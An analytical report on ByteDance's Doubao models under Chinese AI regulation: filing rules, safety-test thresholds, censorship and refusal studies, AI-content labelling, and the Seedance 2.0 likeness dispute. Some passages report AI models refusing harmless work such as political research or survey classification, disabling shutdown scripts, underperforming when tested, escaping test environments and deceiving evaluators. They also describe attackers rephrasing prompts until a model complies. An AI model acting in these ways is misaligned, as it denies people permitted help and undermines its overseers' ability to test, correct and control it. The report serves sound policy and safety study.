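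Later filings cover new kinds of product. In July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven AI services that run on phones. TMTPost's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务备案信息* lists a "Nubia Doubao" model alongside services from Apple, Huawei, vivo and Xiaomi. ITBear's *北京市生成式AI服务再添新成员 豆包手机助手成功完成备案* (2026) reported the same month that the Doubao phone assistant had completed its filing in Beijing. Nubia is a handset brand, so these are probably the same service. Neither report says whether the applicant, which is accountable to the CAC, was the phone maker or a ByteDance company.

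### Businesses that build on Doubao

Most businesses that use a Doubao model do not need a full filing of their own. For example, if a travel company buys access through Volcano Engine and only its staff use the model, the Interim Measures do not apply to the company. If it puts a chatbot on its website that sends customers' questions straight to the model, it can rely on ByteDance's filing for the model. It must still register the chatbot with the local cyberspace office if the chatbot can influence opinion. On Han Kun's broad reading, a customer service bot open to anyone could well meet that condition.

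The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 133 new filings and 224 new registrations in September and October 2026, with 955 registrations in all. A registered service must show the name of the underlying model and its filing number, or the service's own registration number, in a prominent place or on its product page. Users of the travel company's chatbot should therefore be able to find out that it runs on a ByteDance model.

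Registration is for services that call a filed model directly. If the travel company retrained the model on its own data, it would presumably need a full filing, because its customers would be using a model that the CAC had not reviewed. Mercedes-Benz filed its voice assistant nationally even though the assistant uses Skylark. The Beijing Municipal Government describes the assistant as Mercedes-Benz's own large model, which may explain the national filing.

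ByteDance's customers remain responsible for their own compliance even after ByteDance has filed. The Cyberspace Administration of China's definition of a provider includes companies that offer a service through a programming interface, and Article 9 holds a provider responsible for generated content as if it had produced that content itself. Volcano Engine and its customer can therefore both have duties for the same answer. App stores also do some enforcement. Han Kun recounts that in July 2023 a leading store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services in China, telling developers that they lacked the necessary licences.

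### What the national standard tests

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the English title of GB/T 45654-2025, lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern "socialist core values". They include subverting state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, and false and harmful information.
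- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health.
- Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property or revealing trade secrets.
- Seven concern other people's rights, including health, reputation, privacy and the use of their likeness.
- Two apply to sensitive uses such as medical information and finance, where an answer may be badly wrong or simply no help.

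The checks begin with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, a developer must examine a random sample. If more than 5% contains illegal or "unhealthy" material, meaning anything in the first four groups, the developer may not collect from that source. It must sample again after collection, and may not train on the data if the sample exceeds the same limit. It must then filter the remaining data. A developer that uses foreign data must combine it with domestic data in a reasonable proportion, though the standard gives no ratio.

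For the finished model, the developer prepares a list of sensitive keywords and several banks of test questions. The main numbers are as follows.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries, with weekly updates |
| Questions on the 31 risks | At least 2,000, with monthly updates |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 |
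| Training data, human check | At least 96% acceptable among 4,000 or more items of each type, such as text or images |
| Training data, software check | At least 98% acceptable in a sample of 10% or more |
| Model answers, human and software checks | At least 90% acceptable in each, on 1,000 or more questions |
| Refusals where the model should refuse | At least 95%, on 300 or more questions |
| Refusals where the model should answer | No more than 5%, on 300 or more questions |

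The 90% mark is in the standard's main text. The refusal rates and question bank sizes are in an appendix labeled "for reference", so they are formally weaker, but a developer would be unwise to ignore them when applying to the CAC.

The limit on unnecessary refusals shapes how ByteDance trains Doubao. The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A general-purpose chatbot that refused all political questions would fail, so its developer has to train it to give acceptable answers on these subjects.

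The standard sets no separate pass mark for accuracy, though it requires measures to reduce errors and bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". On a politically sensitive subject, the mainstream view in China may be the official one, so a developer could better meet this requirement by making the model less candid.

Some requirements would help with almost any kind of safety. Developers must check their code for vulnerabilities, look for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), and monitor incoming messages for attacks. But the numerical tests assess the model's written answers to questions.

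### What a 90% pass mark means

Suppose a model gives an unacceptable answer to 8% of the questions in a large test bank. In a random sample of 1,000 answers, an average of 80 would be unacceptable, and the limit is 100. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 8.6, which puts the limit more than two standard deviations above the average, so the model would pass about 99% of the time. A model with a failure rate of 10% would pass roughly half the time, and one with a rate of 12% only about 3% of the time.

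The test is therefore reasonably good at catching a model that is clearly over the limit, but the limit is generous. The 8% model would give about 800,000 unacceptable answers to ten million comparable prompts. The standard applies the 90% mark to the model's output before any other processing, so a filter in the app could still stop some of those answers from reaching users.

The test questions deliberately concentrate on the 31 risks, whereas many people ask a chatbot about recipes or homework. Suppose, for illustration, that one everyday prompt in 1,000 resembles a test question and that the model handles all the others properly. Ten million everyday prompts would then produce about 800 unacceptable answers.

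An attacker may succeed much more than 8% of the time, because they can rephrase the request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 57% of the time. Estimating the everyday failure rate would take a random sample of real conversations, and the risk from attackers would have to be estimated through proper red-teaming.

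A model can also have a high average score despite a serious weakness. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 each on some risks, such as invasion of privacy, so a sample of 1,000 would include about ten on each of these. The model could fail all ten questions on one risk and lose only one percentage point, and the standard sets no minimum score for each risk.

The developer also has considerable control over the test. It builds the question banks, and the standard encourages developers to use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. The Chinese text of the standard does not require them to keep those questions out of the final test, so a model could score well partly because developers had used the same questions to improve it. Regulators can guard against this by using their own questions, but the standard does not require them to.

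### How much a completed filing proves

A filing is a mandatory check before launch, and the regulator keeps some influence afterwards. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem (including by retraining the model), and report it to the authorities.

The test results are not public, and Article 19 requires officials and testing bodies to protect trade secrets and personal information they see during a review. This rule is sensible because developers would otherwise be reluctant to hand over details of their training data. However, the Interim Measures do not forbid a developer from publishing its own results. ByteDance could publish Doubao's pass rates with a sample of the questions, which would make the filing far more informative without exposing much that a competitor could use.

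It is also uncertain how strictly companies follow the standard between reviews. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, questions in an introductory note whether the stricter requirements can be enforced when Chinese developers compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. For a company like ByteDance, the burdensome parts would be clearing the rights to training data and repeating the assessment after each important update, and outsiders can't see either of these.

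A filing is weak evidence that a model poses little frontier risk, even if ByteDance followed every requirement. An evaluator testing for terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws" might ask how to make explosives, and a refusal would be some evidence of safety. But none of the 31 risks covers a model that hides its abilities, resists being switched off or breaks into a computer while doing a task, so a Doubao model could do all three and still pass.

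### Whether the rules of 2026 add frontier risks

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026) warns that models may break rules to finish a task, access systems without permission, deceive evaluators or hide what they can do. It refers to reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, and escaped a test environment to attack real systems. It also discusses agents that start cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate goal. The preface says that self-improving AI could develop faster than people can foresee or control.

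TC260 prepared the framework under the CAC's guidance, with help from the CAC's data and technology centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is therefore reasonable evidence of the regulator's concerns. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found growing worry about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the previous year's version.

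The framework does not add these risks to the filing test. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that the framework is non-mandatory guidance, although regulators can assess companies against it when supervising them. A regulator could ask ByteDance how it prevents an agent from exceeding its permissions, but GB/T 45654-2025 sets no pass mark for the answer.

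That could change, since guidance has become a national standard within about a year before. GB/T 45654-2025 itself grew out of a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. However, the drafters would need a different kind of test, because adding more questions to the bank would not be enough to find out whether a model resists shutdown or behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation. Testers would have to give the model tools and a task and watch what it does.

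Other recent measures also do not include a binding frontier test. The revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI, but AI Safety in China concluded that the new clause creates no binding obligations for developers. TC260 has also published a 90-page report on agents, which AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes as mostly about near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use. The report also includes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, so it at least touches on loss of control. In October 2026 AI Safety in China reported on draft AI laws by Chinese experts, but these are proposals, not government rules.

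ByteDance has some opportunity to influence future AI standards and guidance. The companies named as drafters of GB/T 45654-2025 include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, but no Douyin or Volcano Engine company. However, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology is named as a drafter of a TC260 guide to securing AI applications, which the committee released for comment in January 2026.

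## Content controls in Doubao's training and answers

The regulator's list shows that a Doubao model completed its filing, but not what ByteDance did to make it pass. Volcano Engine's 2025 white paper on generative AI security provides much of that detail, describing how the company filters training text, trains a model to handle sensitive questions, and checks answers before and after launch.

The white paper covers the Doubao models that Volcano Engine sells to businesses. The public chatbot runs on models from the same family, so much of the same training presumably applies to it, though it may have its own filters. The white paper is also sales material, and it describes safety procedures without giving test results. It is therefore better evidence of what ByteDance intends than of how well the controls work.

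### Screening the training text

Volcano Engine says it reviews the sources of its training data under GB/T 45652, the national standard for data used to train generative models. According to the introductory note in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of an earlier draft, safety in the standard includes protecting people from physical harm and preventing disinformation, as well as censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and material that shows China in an unflattering light. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy of the full text when it published the translation, so a customer would have had trouble finding out exactly what the standard required of Doubao's data.

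The company then grades text as P0, P1 or P2 for risk and as 0, 1 or 2 for quality, but it does not define the grades. Software companies usually use P0 for the most serious problems, so here it may mark text that should never reach the model.

Volcano Engine sorts Chinese and English text using word lists and filter models, including dedicated filters for English text and specialist subjects. A word list is quick to run and easy to change, but it cannot distinguish a news report about a bombing from instructions for making a bomb. A filter model is trained on labelled examples to recognise types of content, so it can make that distinction, though it sometimes makes mistakes. A further model removes low-quality material.

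Staff update the data-cleaning rules every week, mainly to target political content, pornography and other illegal material. A weekly schedule makes particular sense for politics, where a name can become sensitive overnight. But a new rule affects only future training. If a model has already learned from text containing the name, the company has to train it further or filter the finished service.

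For each round of training, the company checks samples, runs targeted attack tests and keeps the reports. It also keeps old versions of its cleaning rules so engineers can later work out what went into a model. This would be good practice whatever the filters were for. If a model started giving dangerous medical advice, for example, the records could help engineers find the text responsible.

Filtering the training text can't keep all objectionable content out of a model's answers. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, argue that developers train on far too much text to remove everything objectionable from it, and that a model can still make up objectionable statements after filtering. Heavy filtering also removes useful text. A filter that removed every mention of suicide would also remove advice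 on preventing it.

### Three kinds of reply

In post-training, Volcano Engine divides sensitive questions into three groups:

- A red-line question gets a fixed fallback reply.
- A high-risk question gets an "authoritative correct" answer (权威正确口径).
- A grey question gets the authoritative answer plus wording that reduces risk and guides the user's values.

The Chinese term for the authoritative answer includes the word *koujing* (口径), which often means an agreed line that officials or spokespeople all follow. The agreed line on vaccines may be sound medical advice, but if a minister has suddenly disappeared from public life, it is whatever the government has announced, which may be very little.

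Volcano Engine gives no examples of the questions in each group and does not explain who sorts them. It is also unclear how much of this behavior the model itself learns. The company describes the replies as a mixture of safety alignment and fallback policy, so a separate program may supply some of the fixed replies.

Users can easily recognise a fixed refusal, but they are much less likely to notice an official line, because it reads like any other fluent answer and gives no sign of what it leaves out. The authoritative replies also give the model a safe answer on the political subjects where GB/T 45654-2025 limits refusals.

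### Tests, release and sensitive dates

Volcano Engine has built several question banks based on GB/T 45654-2025. It also has an attack team that works on a regular schedule with the staff who review and label content. When the team finds a bad answer, the company uses it to adjust the model's training and reply policies. This is closer to real red-teaming than a fixed test is, but Volcano Engine doesn't say how large the team is, how often its attacks succeed, or whether it looks for anything beyond bad answers.

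Before release, a model goes through a final safety scan and must pass a set of checks called release gates. The company then releases it gradually and monitors it, with a plan for returning to the previous version if something goes wrong. Because the rollout is gradual, a mistake that every test missed reaches only some users at first. The white paper does not specify the score a model needs to pass the gates, or whether anyone can overrule them.

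Volcano Engine also tightens its review and assigns a special team during emergencies and "major sensitive" periods. It names no dates, but likely examples are the 4 June anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and major Party meetings. Doubao may therefore answer the same question differently during these periods, so results from an outside test in one week may not hold for the rest of the year.

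### Filters on live conversations

Volcano Engine sells customers a "firewall" for AI applications and says its ability to detect attacks comes from experience with Doubao. It checks inputs for attempts to override the model's instructions, hides personal information in them and blocks requests designed to waste computing power. It checks outputs for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. It can also flag an answer that contradicts reference material supplied with the question, although this feature was still in preview.

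ByteDance detects harmful output using the large amount of content data it has accumulated, presumably from years of moderating its video and news apps. Few AI companies have comparable data. The list of harmful topics does not mention politics, but the company says the filter also meets compliance requirements for input and output, which in China include political requirements.

Ablove and colleagues observed the chatbot's own filters by recording the data that passed between a web browser and Doubao's servers. When Doubao blocked a question, it generated no answer and showed the user a short apology and a pop-up message suggesting another topic. When it blocked an answer, it wrote most of the text, stopped abruptly and added the same apology.

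The servers also sent a hidden risk code with values from 0 to 13, and every blocked exchange carried one of four values. This suggests that Doubao sorts conversations into more categories than allowed and blocked, though the study does not establish what the other values mean.

The Standardization Administration of China requires providers to set and announce a rule for dealing with users who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" material, such as by suspending their access. A crude rule could lock out someone who keeps writing about hurting themselves.

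### Two questions followed through the controls

The table below applies Volcano Engine's general description to two questions as an illustration. The company has not published how it treats either question.

| Control | "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" | "I want to hurt myself. How should I do it?" |
|---|---|---|
| Source screening | Staff reject a site with many banned political articles | Staff reject a forum that encourages self-harm |
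| Risk grades and filters | Filters remove accounts of the crackdown | Filters remove instructions but should keep advice on prevention |
| Trained reply | Red line: a fixed refusal | Red line for the method, perhaps with official health advice |
| Question banks and red-teaming | Testers ask about the event in several languages | Testers include both direct and indirect signs of distress |
| Release gate | A detailed account counts as a failure | A description of a method counts as a failure |
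| Input filter | The service refuses before the model answers | The service refuses, or passes the message on for a careful reply |
| Output filter | The service stops an account of the crackdown | The service stops a description of a method |
| Sensitive periods | Review becomes stricter before 4 June | Review might become stricter after a widely reported suicide |

Some of the political column matches what outsiders have seen. Ablove and colleagues found that Doubao blocked this question at the input stage every time they asked it, in both Simplified and Traditional Chinese.

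The same system handles both questions because the rules treat them as examples of the same problem. GB/T 45654-2025 puts endangering someone's "physical or mental health" in the same list of risks as undermining national unity, so a developer can use one set of labellers, filters and release checks for both. Much of the system that enforces the political controls also keeps dangerous instructions away from users, so ByteDance could not remove those controls by switching off a separate censorship system.

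A fixed refusal works if the aim is to keep people from discussing Tiananmen. But a person in distress needs a reply that takes the danger seriously and directs them to help, and "let's talk about something else" could make things worse. Volcano Engine's three groups do not include a special reply for someone in danger, though the authoritative answer could serve as one if the company based it on good clinical advice.

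The standard also gives political content more weight. Its minimum requirements for the keyword list and for the questions a model should refuse cover the groups on socialist values and discrimination, but not the group that includes harm to health. A developer that met only the minimum could have thorough political filters but little protection against self-harm. Volcano Engine goes beyond the keyword minimum by including self-harm in its output filter.

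There is some evidence that Doubao's controls work on ordinary harms. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 58 harmful requests with no political content, on subjects such as hacking, harassment and illegal goods. Doubao refused them all. It also refused 56 of 58 requests for help with political abuses such as rigging elections or persecuting an ethnic group. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash refused about a fifth of those. The requests were in English and their purpose was plainly stated, so the results provide little evidence of how well the controls would work against determined attackers.

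### What customers must do themselves

Volcano Engine shares responsibility for content with its business customers. How much falls on the customer depends on what it buys.

| What the customer does | Volcano Engine's part | The customer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a Doubao model as sold | Screens the training data, controls generated content and inspects the model regularly | Meets the filing or registration rules for its own public service and adds content review for special uses, such as services for children |
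| Fine-tunes a Doubao model | Does the same for the original model and protects the platform | Also checks its own training data and adds content review |
| Uses another company's model on Volcano Engine's platform | Protects the platform | Adds its own content review |
| Runs its own model on rented servers | Keeps the infrastructure secure and reliable | Takes responsibility for the model, its data and its content |

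Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on a customer's own examples. It adjusts the same numbers that earlier safety training adjusted, so it can weaken refusals even if the new examples are harmless. If an online counselling company fine-tunes Doubao on transcripts of friendly conversations, the new model might become warmer but also more willing to go along with a distressed user. Volcano Engine tested only the original model, so it is reasonable to expect the counselling company to test the new one.

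The arrangement is harder on small customers that use another developer's model. A large bank can employ content reviewers, while a start-up may assume that a well-known cloud company has already dealt with the problem. Volcano Engine sells its firewall as a solution, so it earns money from a duty it leaves to customers, though many of them would probably do worse on their own.

### How often the chatbot blocks questions

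In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues asked the public chatbots of five Chinese companies 80 potentially sensitive questions. They asked each question in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, repeating each version five times with web search on. Doubao blocked the fewest questions. It blocked 3 at least once in English (4%), 5 in Simplified Chinese (6%) and 6 in Traditional Chinese (8%). Baidu's chatbot blocked the most, between 74% and 83% depending on the language.

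Nearly nine in ten of Doubao's blocks came at the input stage, and these were consistent across all five attempts. The blocked questions in Chinese included one about the meaning of "May 35th", a coded reference to 4 June.

The researchers counted only blocks that the service imposed from outside the model, so the low rate of blocking does not show that Doubao was the least censored of the five. They recorded the model's own refusals separately and found 11 in Doubao's 1,200 tests. They did not measure how often Doubao gave an official version of events. If the chatbot follows the scheme in the white paper, the authoritative answers to high-risk and grey questions would all have counted as unblocked. The low rate could mean that Doubao was more open than its competitors, or that ByteDance had trained it better to give approved answers.

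Web search can also influence an answer without blocking it. Ablove and colleagues found that 22% of Doubao's search results came from Toutiao, ByteDance's own news platform, which must also follow Chinese content rules.

In *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, Zhang (2025) put identical questions to Doubao, DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie, ChatGPT and Claude and classified each reply by tone, framing and whether it answered the question. Doubao refused or avoided all four questions about the Tiananmen protests. It gave a positive account of the Communist Party, repeating the Party's description of itself as the vanguard of the Chinese people. When Zhang asked why the Party suppresses dissent, Doubao treated the question as misinformation and replied that the Party welcomes feedback through official channels.

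These answers are largely what the white paper would lead one to expect, with silence on some subjects and an approved position on others. Zhang gives examples rather than rates, so the study cannot show how common each kind of answer is.

### Refusals through the developer interface

Liu and colleagues tested Doubao through its API, which lets developers' software send requests directly to the model. They wrote 216 requests about lawful, non-violent political activity. Some asked for help organising people, for example for a petition or a strike, and others asked only for help with research or writing. Half of all the requests supported the government's policy, and the rest opposed it.

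The researchers wrote three versions of each request, set in China, a foreign democracy and invented towns, and changed little except the place names. For minimum-wage policy, they used Guangzhou and Wuhan, Lyon and Marseille, and two fictional towns. This is a good design because a model that is simply cautious about politics should treat all three versions alike.

In English, Doubao refused 98.6% of the requests about China and 61.1% of those about foreign countries, the highest rates among the four Chinese models the researchers compared. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi refused between 70.8% and 90.3% of the requests about China, but only 11.1% to 12.5% of the foreign ones. Doubao seems to limit help with political activity in any country, and especially in China.

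Doubao refused 71 of 72 requests about China. Eighteen asked only for help with research or writing in support of government policy, so it must have refused at least 17 of those. Criticism of the government can't explain this pattern, since a Chinese official would have little reason to object to an article praising a new pension plan. More likely, Doubao avoids a whole type of request because this is easier for ByteDance, or a filter it has built, than deciding which cases are acceptable.

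Doubao also refused requests to organise people more often than requests for solo research or writing, by 49 percentage points across all locations. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media similarly tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that might bring people together.

In a further test in Chinese, the researchers asked the models only to classify the requests, for example by saying whether each was about organising people. Doubao refused to do so in 61 of 72 attempts involving collective political action in China. It refused none of the 24 attempts involving non-political community activities, and the other three Chinese models never refused to classify. An input filter that reacts to the subject before the model processes the task would produce this result, but so could training. Businesses may therefore be unable to use Doubao for some harmless work,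 such as sorting survey responses about local politics.

Liu and colleagues repeated the main experiment in Chinese. For the four Chinese models together, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign countries fell from about 62 percentage points to 18. But heavily qualified or evasive answers, which often directed users to official channels, rose from about 2% of replies to more than 20%. Counting these answers as failures to help widens the gap in Chinese to 32 points. The researchers do not give a Chinese-language refusal rate for Doubao, so its 98.6% rate applies only to English.

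### Comparing the chatbot with the API

The chatbot blocked 4% of questions in English in one study, and the API refused 98.6% of English requests about China in the other. The studies differ too much to show that ByteDance controls the API more strictly. Ablove and colleagues tested the chatbot in March 2025, mostly with requests for information, and counted only blocks imposed by the service. Liu and colleagues tested the API in 2026 with requests for help with political activity, and counted every refusal. The models had probably also changed between the tests. A fair comparison would put the same questions to the chatbot and the API in the same week, in Chinese as well as English, and have people check the answers for omissions.

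Results for other Chinese models also depend heavily on the test. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* summarises a 2026 study, published in PNAS Nexus, that tested nine models on 145 politically sensitive questions. Chinese models refused to answer 30% to 60% of the time, and Western models 0% to 3%. These ranges describe groups of models and don't give a refusal rate for Doubao.

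### The legal reason and the critics' objection

Volcano Engine says it built its content controls to comply with the Interim Measures and the older Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem. This is a good explanation, because the Interim Measures require services to uphold "core socialist values", so ByteDance could not legally offer the Chinese public a version of Doubao that discussed Tiananmen freely.

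Regulation is a weaker explanation for how far the controls reach. Nothing in the Interim Measures obviously requires a model to refuse help with a petition in a foreign city such as Lyon. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may refuse too much because a forbidden answer could harm them far more than an unnecessary refusal. They also consider general safety training and the influence of state media in the training data, but their experiment cannot separate the three causes. Caution about the regulator would explain well why Doubao refused pro-government requests. It doesn't readily explain why Doubao refused so many more foreign requests than its Chinese competitors, which face the same regulator.

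Critics object to the chatbots' answers as well as their refusals. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which examines three other Chinese chatbots including Ernie and Qwen, describes official narratives as built into the products. CEIAS reports that when Chinese models do answer sensitive questions, they sometimes dispute the premise, leave out important facts or make facts up. Users have less reason to look elsewhere after a confident but incomplete answer than after a refusal. This objection is harder to dismiss in Doubao's case because the company, in the white paper, presents authoritative answers and guidance on values as design goals rather than accidents of the training data.

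Some of these problems also affect American models. Fortune (2026) reported research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A study in Nature found that Chinese state media can influence models through training data. In Liu and colleagues' English test, American models refused 22.9% of requests about China and none of the matching foreign ones. The four Chinese models together refused 86.1% of the requests about China and 24.0% of the foreign ones.

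## AI labels, likenesses, minors and phone assistants

ByteDance's filters mostly govern what Doubao writes. The company also makes products that generate video of real people, act as a friend or operate a phone for its owner, and these can harm people in ways a text filter will not catch. China has detailed rules on labelling AI media and, since July 2026, on AI companions, but far less regulation of assistants that operate other companies' apps.

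### Visible and hidden labels

Since 1 September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) have required companies that generate media for the Chinese public to label it in two ways. The explicit label must be easy for people to notice, while the implicit label is stored in the file's data. The explicit label is compulsory for the output most likely to mislead, including imitated voices and generated or altered faces. A chatbot can display its explicit label around the conversation instead of inside every answer, but a file that a user downloads must carry its own.

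The details are in GB 45438-2025, which is compulsory, unlike the standard for the filing tests. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) requires words to the effect of "AI-generated". On an image or video, the height of the lettering must be at least 5% of the picture's shortest side, which is 54 pixels on a video 1,080 pixels wide. A video must show the label at the start for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a short-long, short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI".

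The hidden label is metadata stored in the file alongside the picture or sound. It records that AI made the content, the company whose service produced it, and a reference number.

Platforms that distribute content must check its metadata and add a warning to confirmed or suspected AI content, according to the law firm CMS. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's rules, content counts as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, possibly AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and suspected AI-generated if the platform finds other traces of AI.

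ByteDance often has both sets of duties. If someone makes a clip with Jimeng, ByteDance's image and video generator, and posts it on Douyin, Jimeng should add the visible label and write the hidden one into the file. Douyin should then read the hidden label, warn viewers and add its own details to the metadata.

This works only while the file stays intact. A screen recording creates a new file without the original metadata, and compression or editing can strip it, as with C2PA records. A Doubao answer copied as plain text cannot carry metadata. The rules also let a user ask for a copy without the visible label, if the provider explains the user's own duty to label it and keeps a record for at least six months. If that user sends such a clip through an app that compresses it, it may reach Douyin with neither label. Douyin then depends on the uploader to declare that the clip is AI-generated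 or on its own software to detect it.

In September 2026 the CAC reported that Douyin and other platforms had improved this software and expanded their databases of manipulated faces and cloned voices, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The CAC also reported that Doubao and three rival chatbots had improved their compliance with the labelling rules. It gave no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how many unlabelled clips Douyin misses.

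### Penalties over missing labels

Regulators began acting against apps within three months. MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) reported in November 2025 that regulators had summoned the operators of "a batch of" apps, ordered corrections and removed apps from stores or shut them down. Another campaign targeted people who posted unlabelled material. By February 2026 the authorities had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026).

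On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that inspectors had found labelling failures in three ByteDance products: Jimeng, the video editor Jianying, and Maoxiang (Catbox), an app where people create and talk to AI characters. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, reported that the CAC found breaches of the Cybersecurity Law and of the rules on generative AI and labelling. Local regulators summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the problem, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible.

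Some English reports, including TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026), use ByteDance's overseas names for the editor (CapCut) and the generator (Dreamina), but the action concerned the Chinese products. The CAC did not name Doubao.

Reuters noted that the authorities gave no details of the penalties. It is also unclear whether the apps lacked visible labels, hidden ones or both. A clip with no visible label can mislead viewers straight away, while a missing hidden label mainly makes it harder for the next platform to recognise the clip as AI-generated.

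Even so, the April notice is better evidence than anything ByteDance has published about its labels, because a regulator inspected the products and found that they fell short. The rules had been in force for almost eight months by then, and ByteDance could hardly blame vague instructions, since the standard specifies even the height of the lettering. The CAC's more favourable report in September suggests that the company has improved since, although that report named Doubao and Douyin, not the three products from April.

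### Real faces and protected characters in Seedance 2.0

Chinese law protected people's faces and voices well before ByteDance released its video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. The Civil Code forbids infringing someone's likeness rights through digital forgery. Rules on AI-generated and altered media, in force since January 2023, require companies that offer face or voice editing to remind users to get consent from the person whose face or voice is edited. This is a weak safeguard because users can ignore the reminder.

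ByteDance opened the model for testing on Jimeng on Saturday 7 February. On Monday 9 February, Pan Tianhong, a popular technology blogger, showed that it could imitate his voice and recreate his company's office from a single photo. Pan took this as proof that ByteDance had trained the model on his company's videos, according to ECNS's *ByteDance's new AI video model draws copyright scrutiny after viral debut* (2026). That evening another blogger published a message in which a ByteDance employee told a group of creators that "the boundary of creativity is respect" and that the model did not currently support real people as its main reference material.

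ByteDance also suspended a feature that generated a person's voice from a photo of their face, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* adds that Jimeng began blocking uploads of celebrities' faces and checking users' identities before they could make videos of themselves. ByteDance introduced these limits after the first public tests, shortly before the official launch on 12 February.

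The limits did not stop clips of film stars from spreading. Some clips may have predated the limits, and a user could presumably still describe a famous person in words without uploading a photo. One widely shared video showed Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, accused ByteDance of using American works without permission "on a massive scale", according to AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also condemned the use of its members' likenesses.

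ByteDance responded on 15 February with a statement, published by SHOOTonline, saying it had heard the concerns and was "taking steps to strengthen current safeguards" against the unauthorised use of intellectual property and likenesses by users. This wording attributes the misuse to users and does not address what ByteDance had trained the model on.

The studios were not satisfied, and Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures each sent a cease-and-desist letter. On 20 February the MPA sent its own, its first to a major AI company. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported that the MPA wanted "far more than general statements" and asked ByteDance to explain in writing by 27 February exactly what it had done.

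ByteDance then postponed the model's international release, which people close to the company confirmed on 16 March, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026). The next day, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch wrote to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, calling the company's pledges "a delay tactic" and demanding that it shut the model down, according to *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* (2026), from Blackburn's office.

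The pause was short. By 25 March paying users of CapCut in several countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico, had access to the model, and American users followed on 7 April. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) lists the safeguards that came with it:

- Users cannot make videos from images or footage that contain real faces.
- Filters try to stop people generating protected characters without permission.
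- An invisible watermark is meant to let ByteDance recognise a video even after someone has altered it or posted it elsewhere.
- Visible watermarks and C2PA records, which CapCut already used, identify the video as AI-made.

The block on real faces is probably the strongest of these measures because the software only has to detect a face, without working out whose it is or whether that person agreed. It also prevents honest uses, such as animating a photo of one's own grandmother. CapCut describes the block as part of the "initial rollout", so ByteDance may intend to relax it.

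Protected characters are harder to block. A user can describe Darth Vader without using the name, and a filter strict enough to catch every description would also block many original villains. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported that testers could still obtain "likeness-adjacent" characters through inventive prompts, but did not identify the testers or give their success rate. CapCut says an outside red-teaming partner helped test the model, but does not name the partner or give the results.

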